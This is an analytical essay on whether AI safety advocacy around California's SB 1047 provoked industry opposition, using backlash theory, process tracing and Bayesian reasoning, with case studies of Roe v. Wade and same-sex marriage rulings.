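# Did AI safety advocacy provoke its own opposition? Testing claims of backlash

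## What a backlash claim says and how it can be tested

AI safety advocacy is the organized effort by nonprofits, philanthropic funders, researchers and a few AI companies to win rules against severe harms from advanced AI. Its best-known US bill, SB 1047, would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed it in September 2024. Over the following two years the opposition became richer and better organized. Members of Congress and the White House tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and technology investors and executives backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Some observers concluded that the advocacy had provoked this opposition and had done more harm than good. The first part of that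 conclusion is a provocation claim, meaning a claim that a named piece of advocacy caused, enlarged, hastened or redirected a named piece of opposition.

Almost everyone who takes a position on such claims has a reason to want a particular answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has since launched an AI super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's bad opinion of AI. If safety groups started the fight, money spent against them looks like self-defence. Sacks also accused a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic of seeking favourable rules through "fear-mongering", which Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called a convenient line for people who want AI to develop faster. Critics closer to the movement have a strategy to defend. The policy writer Anton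 Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, judged that the fight over the bill had left behind a public anti-safety coalition. A year later, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warned that a mass movement would probably do more harm than good. Safety advocates have the most obvious motive, since the charge is against them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, observed that the slippery-slope objection to the bill would apply equally to any AI regulation, which would mean that people who hold it were going to oppose some regulation eventually. Other advocates respond to a cold reception by calling for bolder speech. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, argues that listeners treat the fear of AI as shameful when speakers act ashamed of it.

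### Backlash and ordinary opposition

The political scientist Eric Patashnik published a book-length theory of backlash, *Countermobilization*, in 2023. Brown University's summary of the book lists three triggers: a policy imposes losses, overreaches, or challenges arrangements to which people are strongly attached. In Patashnik's argument, as SoRelle (2025) describes it in a review, the people who stand to lose also need means, such as money and organization, and opportunities, such as a court or another legislature to turn to when one legislature refuses them. Patashnik studied policies that met little resistance, such as the savings and loan bailout, as well as policies that met a great deal. On the podcast Trending Globally, he added that the risk rises when costs fall on an organized constituency. Large AI developers fit this description closely, because a safety law would put its costs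 on a few firms with money, and a federal system gives them governors, Congress, the courts and elections as places to fight.

SoRelle objects that theories of interest-group politics already predict that whoever bears a concentrated cost will organize against it, so calling every such case "backlash" adds little. SoRelle would reserve the word for reactions to a loss of status. That definition would exclude most corporate lobbying on AI, which concerns money and freedom of action, but it might include the resentment of engineers and investors who feel that safety campaigners have cast them as villains.

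In *Backlash Against Rights*, Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez (2026) distinguish backlash from pushback, following Madsen and colleagues (2018), who complained that scholars use backlash as a "folk notion". Pushback tries to block or reverse a decision through established channels and accepts the authority of the body that made it, while backlash attacks the channels or the authority. A company that lobbies a legislature to vote down a safety bill is pushing back. A campaign for federal preemption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, is closer to backlash because it aims to take the power to legislate away from the states. The fit is imperfect, though, because Congress is also an established channel.

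Both proposals sort reactions by their motive or aim, and neither settles what caused them. An industry might seek to override state law even if no safety group had ever asked for a bill. As the political scientist Alex Kustov points out in Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), anyone who alleges a backlash is guessing at what would have happened without the event that supposedly set it off. Testing such a claim therefore requires causal definitions. Counter-mobilization is organized action that aims to defeat or reverse what another group seeks or has won. Baseline opposition is the opposition that would have existed without the advocacy under judgment. Backlash is the counter-mobilization that a policy or campaign provoked beyond that baseline. If an industry spends $100 million against safety rules and would have spent $80 million anyway, the backlash is $20 million. The first figure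 can come from public records, but the second has to be estimated, and most disagreements about provocation are about its size.

Kustov writes about *public* backlash, which must be intense, lasting and widespread, and must threaten the cause that provoked it. Little in the AI dispute meets that standard. Leicht, for example, credits popular support for AI regulation with helping to defeat a proposed federal moratorium, which would have temporarily barred states from enforcing their own AI laws. The claims worth testing are therefore about companies, investors and officials.

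### When countermovements form

The most cited sociological account of when organized opposition to a movement arises is by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996). *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of the field, summarizes their three conditions. First, the original movement shows clear signs of success, such as putting its issue on the public agenda or influencing legislation. Second, it threatens the interests of some group, and the threat spreads further when the issue touches broad symbols such as prosperity or freedom than when it concerns, say, one stretch of forest. Third, elites are available to support the opposition with resources, although they may prefer an ordinary pressure group to a movement. Meyer and Staggenborg also expected such conflicts to arise more readily in federal states, where levels of government compete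 with one another.

The condition about success complicates every provocation claim. If opponents organize because a campaign is winning, strong opposition is partly a sign that the campaign was effective, and the same event can be cited as proof both that it worked and that it backfired. Vidomus reports broad agreement among scholars that crushing victories rarely produce countermovements, because the losers see no hope of reversal. Early and partial wins are more likely to provoke them. Vidomus cites Kim Voss's research on the Knights of Labor, a nineteenth-century American labour organization that grew very fast, won quickly, and collapsed when its gains provoked a countermovement of employers that it could not answer. By this logic, a bill that a legislature passes and a governor vetoes is close to the worst case, because it shows opponents the threat and leaves them free to act. This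 is an inference from other fields, and there are few AI cases to check it against.

### Five things the claim can mean

"The advocacy provoked the opposition" can mean that advocacy created the opposition, enlarged it, hastened it, determined its target or shaped its form. People switch between these meanings in argument, often from a strong one to a weaker one when challenged. Testing each meaning requires a different comparison.

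| Advocacy… | What would have happened without it | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| created the opposition | No organized opposition | Similar industries or states where nobody campaigned for safety rules |
| enlarged it | The same opponents with less money and fewer staff | Their spending and hiring before the campaign, and the trend those figures were already on |
| hastened it | The same opposition at a later date | Plans the opponents had already made, and other events that would have set them off |
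| chose its target | The same effort against other bills or candidates | How opponents treated similar targets with no link to safety groups |
| shaped its form | The same opponents using other methods | What the same people did in earlier political fights |

Leicht's essay on the veto can be read as making more than one kind of backlash claim. Leicht writes that the safety coalition was well established before the fight over SB 1047 and the opposition was not, and that any later bill would meet opponents ready to mobilize early. Read strictly, this means the fight created the opposition. It could as easily mean that the fight only made the opposition organize sooner, if the companies and investors involved would have organized once any serious bill appeared. Leicht also grants that the battle lines would have hardened even if Newsom had signed the bill. There is some evidence that the quarrel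 was older than the bill. In an interview with Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, compared the two camps to the Jets and the Sharks of *West Side Story* and admitted to having underestimated how toxic the division already was. If the quarrel did come first, the bill did not create it, though it may have given it money and a purpose.

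Growth of the opposition is probably the most common real effect, and research on gun politics suggests how to look for it. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) followed 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States from 1945 to 2015. Groups on both sides grew during policy fights, but the side with steadier revenue sustained its growth for longer. A campaign can therefore cause lasting growth among its opponents and only temporary growth on its own side, which a count taken at the height of the fight would miss.

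The form of the opposition is the easiest thing to wrongly attribute to advocacy. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Daniel Eth describes Leading the Future as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. If Eth is right, the choice of a super PAC came from crypto's success and can be explained without SB 1047. The choice of whom to spend against could still have come from the safety debate.

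### The causal chain and the evidence each link leaves

A complete provocation story has five stages: advocacy, a perceived threat, a decision to mobilize, the deployment of money and people, and a policy outcome. Process tracing tests a causal story about one case by looking for the evidence each step should have left. According to Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), an analyst has to start with description, establishing how things stood at a series of particular moments before arguing about what led from one to the next, which is why dates matter.

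To link advocacy to perceived threat, the evidence should show that future opponents knew about the advocacy and objected to it. Memos, letters to investors, trade association warnings to members and formal comments on a draft bill can all show this if they are dated and name what they object to. It also matters whether opponents object to a campaign or to a law. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of organizations that contest climate policy, argues that state action provokes opposition more readily than activism does, because laws are widely noticed, raise costs and offer a single target. If that holds for AI, opponents' documents should show a much clearer reaction to the introduction of a bill than to an open letter or a report. Where documents are missing, comparing places can help. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018)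 examined Senate voting and found that the Democratic vote rose most in counties with many rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. It argues that opposing voters turn out when organizations on their own side present the movement's likely victory as a threat to them. Those organizations may have their own motives for doing so.

The decision to mobilize is made in private, and it is the stage people most often misrepresent afterward. Once a super PAC exists, its founders want donors and good press, which gives them a reason to say that extremists left them no choice. Safety groups raise money too, and having a powerful enemy helps them do it. The most useful statements date from before anyone had a reason to distort the story, such as a message to a prospective donor, a planning document, minutes of a board meeting, or a job advertisement for a lobbyist. These documents usually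 become public through leaks, lawsuits or memoirs, often years later.

The best records cover money and staff. Federal lobbyists file quarterly reports that list the issues they worked on, often with bill numbers, and super PACs disclose their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. These filings establish amounts and dates but seldom include the reasons for the payments.

Commentators tend to assume the last link, from deployment to outcome, when they should demonstrate it. A bill that faced heavy lobbying may fail for other reasons. Better evidence would be an amendment that matches a lobbyist's draft, a legislator who changed position after a meeting, or an official's account of the decision. Official accounts may not give the real reasons, though. Leicht thought that Newsom's published reasons for the veto might be convenient messaging, but that they still deserved attention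 because Newsom had chosen them.

A long chain of events can be unlikely even when every step is plausible. If each of the four links between the five stages had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four held would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent.

### Hoop tests, smoking guns and the arithmetic of updating

Collier, building on earlier work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, sorts evidence by what it can prove. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. If SB 1047 created a certain company's AI lobbying operation, for example, the operation must have begun after the company first heard of the bill or had reason to expect it. If filings show the same lobbyists working on AI rules a year before anyone drafted the bill, the claim fails, and its defenders can argue at most that the bill enlarged the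 operation. If the filings begin two months after the bill's introduction, the claim survives, but so does every explanation based on something else that happened in the same months.

In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports the claim, but not finding it proves little. For a super PAC, the evidence might be a message from a founder to a donor, written before the launch, that names the bill as the reason for acting now and says the plan had otherwise been to wait. Few such messages become public, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against the claim.

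Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, showed that both tests are special cases of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It needs three numbers: the prior (how likely the claim seemed beforehand), the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

updated probability = (prior × chance if true) ÷ (prior × chance if true + (1 − prior) × chance if false).

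Suppose an observer gives the claim that advocacy provoked opposition a 40 percent chance of being true, then finds a document that would exist with probability 30 percent if the claim were true and 10 percent if it were false. The document is three times as likely if the claim is true, so the observer's estimate should rise to 67 percent [0.4 × 0.3 ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1)]. Probabilities of 60 and 20 percent would give the same result, because only their ratio affects the update from a given starting point. An observer who started at 20 percent would end at 43 percent.

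In Bennett's own example of a smoking gun, the evidence has a 20 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false, a ratio of four. Finding it raises the same 40 percent prior to 73 percent, while not finding it lowers the prior only to 36 percent. In a hoop test, not finding the evidence changes the probability more than finding it does. If the chances are 95 percent when the claim is true and 60 percent when it is false, finding the evidence raises the probability from 40 to 51 percent, and not finding it lowers the probability to 8 percent.

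The formula helps most with evidence that looks stronger than it is. A super PAC's press release that blames "doomers" for its existence fits the provocation claim. But it would be nearly as likely if the founders had acted from plain commercial interest, because blaming doomers is useful to them either way. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the probability hardly moves. If founders with commercial motives would be even more likely to issue the release, it should lower confidence in the claim. Bennett makes this point about any evidence that fits a rival explanation better. Ten articles that quote one investor's story count as one piece of evidence, since evidence that wholly depends on other evidence adds nothing to it. The numbers remain guesses, and Bennett concedes that social scientists seldom have the data to set them properly, but people who write their guesses down can at least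 see where they disagree.

### The standing rivals

Opposition in nearly every AI case has five possible explanations other than provocation. The most obvious is commercial interest in having no regulation. Companies oppose rules that cost them money whoever proposes them, so if this explanation is right, the same firms should fight privacy, copyright and discrimination bills about as hard as safety bills. A crude version of this explanation doesn't fit the response to SB 1047. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which backed the bill, recorded that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after amendments. Firms in the same business judged their interests differently, so something besides cost may have mattered, but this doesn't show that it was provocation.

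Laws that other groups wanted are a second source of opposition. Unions, artists, civil-rights organizations and parents' groups have all sought AI rules, on subjects such as hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots for children. When an industry complains of a "patchwork" of state laws, much of the patchwork may have nothing to do with safety advocates, and the complaint would have arisen without them. A researcher can check this by looking at which laws the opponents name.

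The administration that took office in January 2025, a few months after the SB 1047 veto, was hostile to regulation in general. Any hardening of federal policy in 2025 followed both events, so its timing cannot show which one caused it. Researchers can separate the two explanations by checking what the same officials and donors said about AI rules before the election. A fourth rival explanation is that opponents copied a tactic from another industry, as with Fairshake. This would mainly weaken claims about the form of the opposition.

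Elite-led mobilization is opposition that organized leaders start for their own reasons, without an angry public behind them. Historians and political scientists have debated it at length in relation to *Roe v. Wade* and gay rights. Such opposition can still be provoked. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* classifies American business's mobilization against the regulatory expansion of the 1970s as backlash. Elites led that mobilization, but they were responding to real laws. Elite leadership weakens a provocation claim only if the leaders would have acted without the advocacy, so evidence that executives organized the opposition doesn't settle the question without evidence of why they did it.

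Several of these explanations may be true at once. Bennett gives the example of a sneeze, which may come from a cold, an allergy, bright light or any combination of them, so evidence of bright light need not count against a cold. Collier likewise warned in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. The arithmetic above assumed that they do, and an analyst who forgets that this is an assumption will treat any proof that opponents had a commercial motive as proof that advocacy did not provoke them.

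The hardest case is overdetermination, in which each of several causes was enough to produce the result. If two people each throw a stone hard enough to break a window and both stones land together, the window would have broken without either one. Similarly, if commercial interest alone would have produced a super PAC in 2025, and anger over SB 1047 alone would have done so too, then the advocacy made no difference to whether the super PAC exists, even though it was a real motive and the founders could honestly say so. It may still have affected the budget or the targets. In joint causation, by contrast, the founders needed both the commercial motive and the anger, so there would have been no super PAC without the advocacy. A diary recording anger at safety campaigners would fit both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence about the other cause, such as whether the same donors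 were already raising money before the bill. The answer determines how much harm to include in an estimate of net impact, which compares the good and the harm an effort caused with what would have happened without it.

### Hirschman's warning

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to be wary of backlash claims. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he collected the arguments used against two centuries of reform, from the French Revolution through the extension of the vote to the welfare state, and found that the same few recurred. One was the perversity thesis, which holds that an attempt to push society in one direction will move it in the other. This argument is appealing because it lets a speaker oppose a reform while claiming to share its goal. Kustov gives an example from the 1950s, when opponents of school desegregation in the United States warned, often disingenuously, that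 fast integration would stir up white resentment and hurt the cause of equal education. People who want no AI rules can just as easily say that safety advocates are harming their own cause.

Hirschman was describing a habit of argument and did not deny that reforms sometimes backfire. The Knights of Labor, for example, provoked the employers who broke them. Kustov, who thinks genuine public backlash is rare, gives a recent American case in which the Alabama Supreme Court granted legal personhood to frozen embryos and a wave of legislation to protect fertility treatment followed. Because people make the perversity argument about nearly every reform, hearing it made about AI safety is weak evidence that the argument is true there, with a likelihood ratio near one. For the same reason, the argument's bad history is no evidence against it in a particular case.

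## Abortion and gay rights: two backlash claims put to the test

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects a woman's choice to end a pregnancy until the fetus is viable, or able to live outside the womb. Many Americans believe that the ruling created the country's conflict over abortion. Scholars have examined this backlash claim more closely than any other, and people still use it to predict what will happen when other groups win in court. *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (Greenhouse and Siegel, 2011) gives an example from 2010. Vaughn Walker, the federal judge hearing a challenge to California's ban on same-sex marriage, asked the couples' lawyer whether the danger was that they might win, which could stir up the kind of conflict that had plagued politics for thirty years.

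### The case for blaming the Court

People who blame the Court for the backlash argue that by 1970 a number of state legislatures had loosened their abortion laws, and each could look for a compromise that most of its voters would accept. *Roe* then overturned the laws of 46 states at once. A group that loses a vote in a legislature can return the next year with more supporters, but only an amendment or the Court itself can undo a constitutional ruling. They argue that opponents therefore had to organize nationally and influence who became a judge, which meant winning over a political party.

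Greenhouse and Siegel collected many statements of this view. The columnist David Brooks said that Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, had set off "a cycle of political viciousness and counter-viciousness". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought the decision "may well have created the Moral Majority", the conservative Christian organization of the Reagan years. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1992 that *Roe* had fed the dispute by making it national.

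Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a federal appeals judge, made a more careful version of the argument in 1992. Beck (2011) points out in *Fueling Controversy* that Ginsburg knew the conflict was older than the ruling and agreed that the Court should have struck down the Texas law at issue. She objected to the breadth of the opinion. She wrote that a ruling that overturned the Texas law and went no further "might have served to reduce rather than to fuel controversy". Brooks and Sunstein were claiming that the Court created the opposition, or something close to that, whereas Ginsburg was claiming only that it enlarged an existing dispute. Evidence of opposition before 1973 refutes their claim but not hers.

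### What had happened before January 1973

Linda Greenhouse, a journalist who covered the Supreme Court, and Reva Siegel, a legal scholar at Yale, studied documents from the decade before Roe v. Wade and found that legislative reform had started well and then stopped. Between 1967 and 1970, twelve states adopted versions of a model law from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, that allowed abortion for reasons such as the woman's health, rape or likely birth defects. In 1970 four more states, including New York, removed all restrictions early in pregnancy. In 1971 and 1972, liberalizing efforts failed in twelve states. New York's legislature voted in 1972 to bring back the old ban, and the new law survived only because Governor Nelson Rockefeller vetoed the bill. The compromises that the Court is said to have cut short had already become hard to reach.

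The public had not turned against reform. In a Gallup poll published in August 1972, 64 percent of Americans, including 56 percent of Catholics, agreed that the decision to have an abortion should rest solely with a woman and her physician. The opposition came from a better-organized minority. In April 1967 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops voted $50,000 (more than $300,000 in 2011 dollars) for the first year of a national effort against reform. The bishops used the money to begin organizing the National Right to Life Committee. In Michigan, where reformers put the question to a referendum in 1972, their opponents hired an advertising agency, spent $250,000 on radio and television, and won.

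Republican strategists joined in for a different reason, which was to win over Catholics, who had traditionally voted for Democrats. In 1970 a priest in Santa Ana, California, urged parishioners to register as Republicans because the state Democratic Party supported legal abortion, and about two thousand Catholics at fifteen churches did so. California Democrats alleged that the Republican state committee had engineered this as an experiment. In March 1971 Patrick Buchanan, an adviser to President Richard Nixon, called abortion "a rising issue and a gut issue with Catholics". He advised Nixon to publicly reverse a policy that allowed abortions in military hospitals, and Nixon did so within two weeks. During the 1972 election, Republicans attacked the Democratic candidate, George McGovern, as the candidate of "Acid, Amnesty and Abortion", although his position on abortion was much like Nixon's.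 Abortion decided few votes that year, and when the Supreme Court decided *Roe*, Nixon told his aides to "keep out" of it. These events are therefore better evidence of why a party might want a conflict over abortion than of how much the Republicans had changed that conflict by 1973.

The years after the ruling also fit poorly with the idea that it set off an immediate revolt. Greenhouse and Siegel found long delays:

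| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The Southern Baptist Convention reaffirmed its 1971 position, a middle ground between abortion on demand and treating all abortion as murder |
| 1975 | In a Harris survey, 54 percent approved of legal abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, up from 42 percent in 1972; at John Paul Stevens's confirmation hearings for the Supreme Court, no senator asked about *Roe* |
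| 1979 | Republicans in Congress began to vote against abortion at a higher rate than Democrats |
| 1980 | The Republican platform called for judges who respected "the sanctity of innocent human life" |
| Late 1980s | Republican voters became more opposed to abortion than Democratic voters |

The claim that the Court created the opposition fails a hoop test, because a national organization against abortion reform existed nearly six years before the Court ruled. The claim that *Roe* drove conservative Christians into the Republican Party is harder to dismiss, since a cause can take years to work, but something else must explain why the change came when it did. *Roe Rage* (2007), an earlier article by Robert Post and Siegel, quotes evangelical campaigners who had failed to interest fellow believers in what looked like a Catholic cause. Paul Weyrich, a strategist behind the Moral Majority, insisted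 that evangelicals entered politics because the tax authorities threatened the tax exemption of Christian schools that did not meet rules against racial discrimination. Weyrich was speaking years afterward, but an associate of Jerry Falwell, the Moral Majority's leader, remembered it the same way.

The bishops' decision does support a different claim, that the campaigns to liberalize abortion law provoked organized opposition. The bishop who proposed the national effort said at the time that he did so because the number of states with such campaigns had risen from 12 to 31 in about seven months. The Church had always opposed abortion, but the campaigns prompted it to pay for a national organization, and the bishop's statement is close to conclusive evidence of this. Greenhouse and Siegel accept the point. Like Meyer and Staggenborg, they expect opponents to organize once a movement begins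 to succeed, whether in courts or in legislatures. Reformers who had stayed out of court would still have met organized opposition.

### What the ruling may still have done

Randy Beck, a law professor who thinks *Roe* was wrong, accepted the history but disputed its relevance to Ginsburg's argument. His evidence comes from the justices' papers. Blackmun's first draft would have struck down the Texas law as too vague. The companion opinion, on a Georgia law, recognized a right to abortion without saying how late in pregnancy it applied. Five justices, enough to decide the cases, joined both drafts. After the Court heard the cases again, Blackmun's second draft ended the right at about twelve weeks, a line he called "arbitrary". The third draft moved the line to viability, which the justices then put at about 28 weeks. Neither case required the Court to choose a line, and neither side had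 argued about where it should fall.

In Beck's view, this choice made the conflict worse in two ways. It barred legislatures from settling the issue as most other countries do, by limiting either the permitted reasons for abortion or the period in which a woman needs no reason. It also meant that supporters of abortion rights had to defend second-trimester procedures that many people found distressing, which helped their opponents recruit. In a Gallup poll of July 2011, 62 percent of Americans thought abortion should generally be legal in the first three months of pregnancy, and 71 percent thought it should generally be illegal in the next three.

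Greenhouse and Siegel had already answered part of this in a footnote. They argued that a narrower ruling would not have satisfied the bishops, who began organizing when the only reform on offer was the restrictive model law. Beck replied that a settlement can hold even if activists on both sides dislike it, as long as most voters accept it. This is a fair point, but the polls Beck cites date from 2000 to 2011 and cannot show what drove people to organize in the 1970s. Letters or fundraising appeals from 1973 and 1974 that complained specifically about second-trimester abortion would be much better evidence.

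The legal historian Mary Ziegler found that opponents grew in number and reorganized after the ruling. Greenhouse and Siegel themselves mention that the Church gave up its official connection with the National Right to Life Committee soon after *Roe*, which helped a mostly Catholic movement present itself as broader. The history before 1973 cannot show how much of this growth would have happened without the ruling.

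Greenhouse and Siegel's *Backlash to the Future?* (2013) compares the period before *Roe* to a "natural science experiment" that revealed which forces could produce conflict over abortion without judicial review. The comparison shows that conflict can arise without a court, but not that *Roe* added nothing. Testing that would require comparing America after 1973 with an America in which the Court had ruled narrowly or not at all. Courts were also involved before *Roe*. Feminist lawyers challenged New York's ban in 1969, and a federal court struck down Connecticut's in 1972, so some of the opposition in the last years before *Roe* may have been a response to judges. The bishops' decision of 1967 is less open to this doubt, since they were reacting to bills in state legislatures. Greenhouse and Siegel write that the Court may have played a part and that finding out how will take research on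 the years after the ruling.

Of the five possible meanings of "provoked," the evidence rules out only one, that *Roe* created the opposition. The ruling probably enlarged the opposition, though nobody has established by how much. There is little sign that it hastened the opposition, because the Church was already active and evangelicals took years to join. Its clearest effects were on the opposition's target and form. Before 1973, opponents mostly lobbied state legislators. Afterward they also sought to overturn the ruling through a constitutional amendment and different judges.

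### Did the public turn against gay rights?

Many people concluded from *Roe* that courts should move slowly, and in 2013 they applied that lesson to same-sex marriage. That year, the political scientists Benjamin Bishin, Thomas Hayes, Matthew Incantalupo and Charles Anthony Smith noted in *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage?* that Ginsburg, by then a Supreme Court justice, had raised the same concern when discussing abortion. Their main test, *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2016. It defines backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the existing order. This definition covers public opinion but not organized campaigns.

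They first ran an experiment. According to their summary of the research (2016), they recruited 2,402 people over twelve days through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person was randomly assigned to read one of four invented news stories. In one, a state court legalized gay marriage, and in another, the legislature did. A third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, included for comparison, was about gun control. The two legalization stories let the researchers check whether a court provokes more anger than elected politicians do. Participants then reported how warmly they felt toward gays and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. A backlash would have made people who read about gay rights colder or more opposed than those who read about guns, or made them care more about their opposition.

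The researchers found no such difference in the whole sample or among the people they thought most likely to react, such as evangelical Christians and those who strongly favour social hierarchy. If the four groups were equal, each had about 600 people, and on a yes-or-no question a gap of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. The threshold would be higher for evangelicals, who were only part of each group. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large shift but only weak evidence against a small one.

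Reading an invented story may also matter less to people than a real change in the law. On June 26, 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a central part of the Defense of Marriage Act, which had denied federal benefits to same-sex couples, and left in place a decision overturning California's ban on same-sex marriage. Over the next three days, the researchers gave the control version of their survey to new participants, according to a press release from UCI (2015), the university where Smith teaches. They found no significant change in support for same-sex marriage, in the strength of feeling about it or in warmth toward gays and lesbians. *Gay marriage ruling unlikely to cause anti-gay backlash* (Miller, 2013) reported an earlier comparison, in which participants surveyed after the Court's hearings in these cases felt warmer toward gays and lesbians than others surveyed before them.

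Three days is long enough to catch an immediate reaction but too short to show whether a reaction lasts or develops slowly. Longer records help, and they contain one sharp drop. *Frame Spillover* (2018) reports that support for the legality of gay sex fell by eleven points between May and July 2003, as the Court decriminalized it in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Support for other gay rights fell as well. This reaction does not seem to have altered the long-run trend. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016, according to Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*.

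Studies of the 2015 ruling that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide disagree. Research reported in the magazine Inverse found that anti-gay bias fell faster in states that had legalized same-sex marriage themselves, but that there was a "backlash" in the 15 states that had not done so before the ruling. The ruling imposed the change on Nebraska, yet *Backlash or a Positive Response?*, which compares surveys of Nebraskans from before and after the ruling, found significantly higher support for same-sex marriage afterward. The first study measured bias and the second measured support for same-sex marriage, and people can come to accept a law while still disliking those it helps. Overall, the evidence is against a large, lasting public backlash, but smaller reactions in some places remain possible.

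### Opposition without a change of opinion

Gay rights campaigners nevertheless faced referendums, hostile bills and well-funded opponents throughout these years. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), Bishin and colleagues attribute this opposition, which persisted while public opinion moved the other way, to elite-led mobilization. They argue that leaders of established organizations, major donors, strategists and pastors already oppose gay rights and look for opportunities to act. When a court ruling gives them one, they use it to raise money and bring out people who already agree with them, which makes the opposition more visible even if nobody has changed their mind.

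They tested the theory on a case that journalists had treated as a classic backlash. In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in the state. In November 2010 Iowans voted on whether three of its justices should keep their seats, and all three lost, which had not happened to any Iowa justice in 48 years of such elections. If an angry public had brought this about, the campaign's money should have come in small sums from many Iowans. The researchers compared it with the money given to two candidates who were challenging incumbents in Iowa that year:

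| Campaign in Iowa, 2010 | Donors | Average contribution | Share from outside Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the three justices | 6 | about $165,000 | 99% |
| Terry Branstad, for governor | 13,995 | $630 | 24.5% |
| Roxanne Conlin, for the US Senate | 1,623 | $2,251 | 40.4% |

The votes fit the theory as well. The question about the justices was on the back of the ballot, where many people overlook it, and the campaign's advertisements told supporters to turn the ballot over. About 405,000 people who voted for governor in 2002, when Michael Streit, one of the justices, was last on the ballot, skipped the question about him, compared with about 149,000 in 2010. Participation rose most in counties with many evangelicals, and it was not linked to higher overall turnout, though such a link would be expected in a broad public revolt. Meanwhile, support for same-sex marriage in Iowa rose from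 about 27 percent around the time of the ruling to about 36 percent in March 2011.

Six donors paid for the campaign, but more than half of those who voted on each justice chose to remove them, so these results do not show that ordinary voters were unimportant. Only about 27 percent of Iowans agreed with the ruling in 2009, which gave the campaign many existing opponents to draw on. The evidence about evangelicals is from county-level data, which cannot show how any individual voted. Such campaigns in other states also get their contributions from small numbers of donors, although Iowa's was an extreme case.

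Bishin and colleagues are right, by their definition, that Iowa was not a backlash, but it was one by the causal definition. Without the ruling, six donors would have had little reason to spend almost $1 million against three Iowa judges, and the campaign's advertisements attacked the ruling directly. But the organizations behind such campaigns were much older than the ruling. Religious conservatives had been fighting local gay rights laws since the 1970s, and in 2003 their leaders formed an alliance, the Arlington Group, to put marriage bans on the ballot in 13 states. The ruling gave this movement a new target. The effect may have been short-lived, since another justice, David Wiggins, survived a campaign over same-sex marriage in 2012 with 54.5 percent of the vote.

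### Three lessons for other cases

Researchers should date each part of the opposition separately. The journalist Cynthia Gorney wrote in 2005 that *Roe* had created the national right-to-life movement, but the *New York Times* had reported on the bishops' national plan in April 1967. The bishops, the Republican strategists, the evangelicals and the Republican voters took up the issue at different times over about twenty years, so a single event is unlikely to explain all four.

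Tests of backlash claims should also measure public opinion and organized groups separately. Advocates can misuse this distinction by treating surveys that find no public anger as proof that a campaign was harmless. Organized opposition can still do damage, as it did in 2010, when a campaign helped unseat three Iowa Supreme Court justices who had ruled for same-sex marriage.

The third lesson is to ask who gained from mobilizing. Bob Vander Plaats launched the campaign against the Iowa justices sixteen months after the ruling, shortly after he lost the Republican primary for governor. Weyrich said openly in 1979 that social issues were emotional but "better than talking about capital formation". *Conservative Digest*, a magazine published by Weyrich's ally Richard Viguerie, mentioned abortion three times in 1975 and in almost every issue in 1979. Such motives suggest that leaders might have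 found other issues if these had not come along, although they would still have needed ones that could mobilize people. All three lessons apply to the fight over SB 1047, whose opponents included companies and investors with much to gain.

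## The campaign against California's SB 1047

SB 1047 began as an outline that Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the California Senate, published in September 2023 to gather early comments. He introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Three organizations sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a nonprofit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. In 2023, that nonprofit organized a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Encode Justice is a youth group that campaigns on AI. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, called CalCompute. According to Astral Codex Ten, someone made a deal to combine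 what it wanted with what the safety groups wanted.

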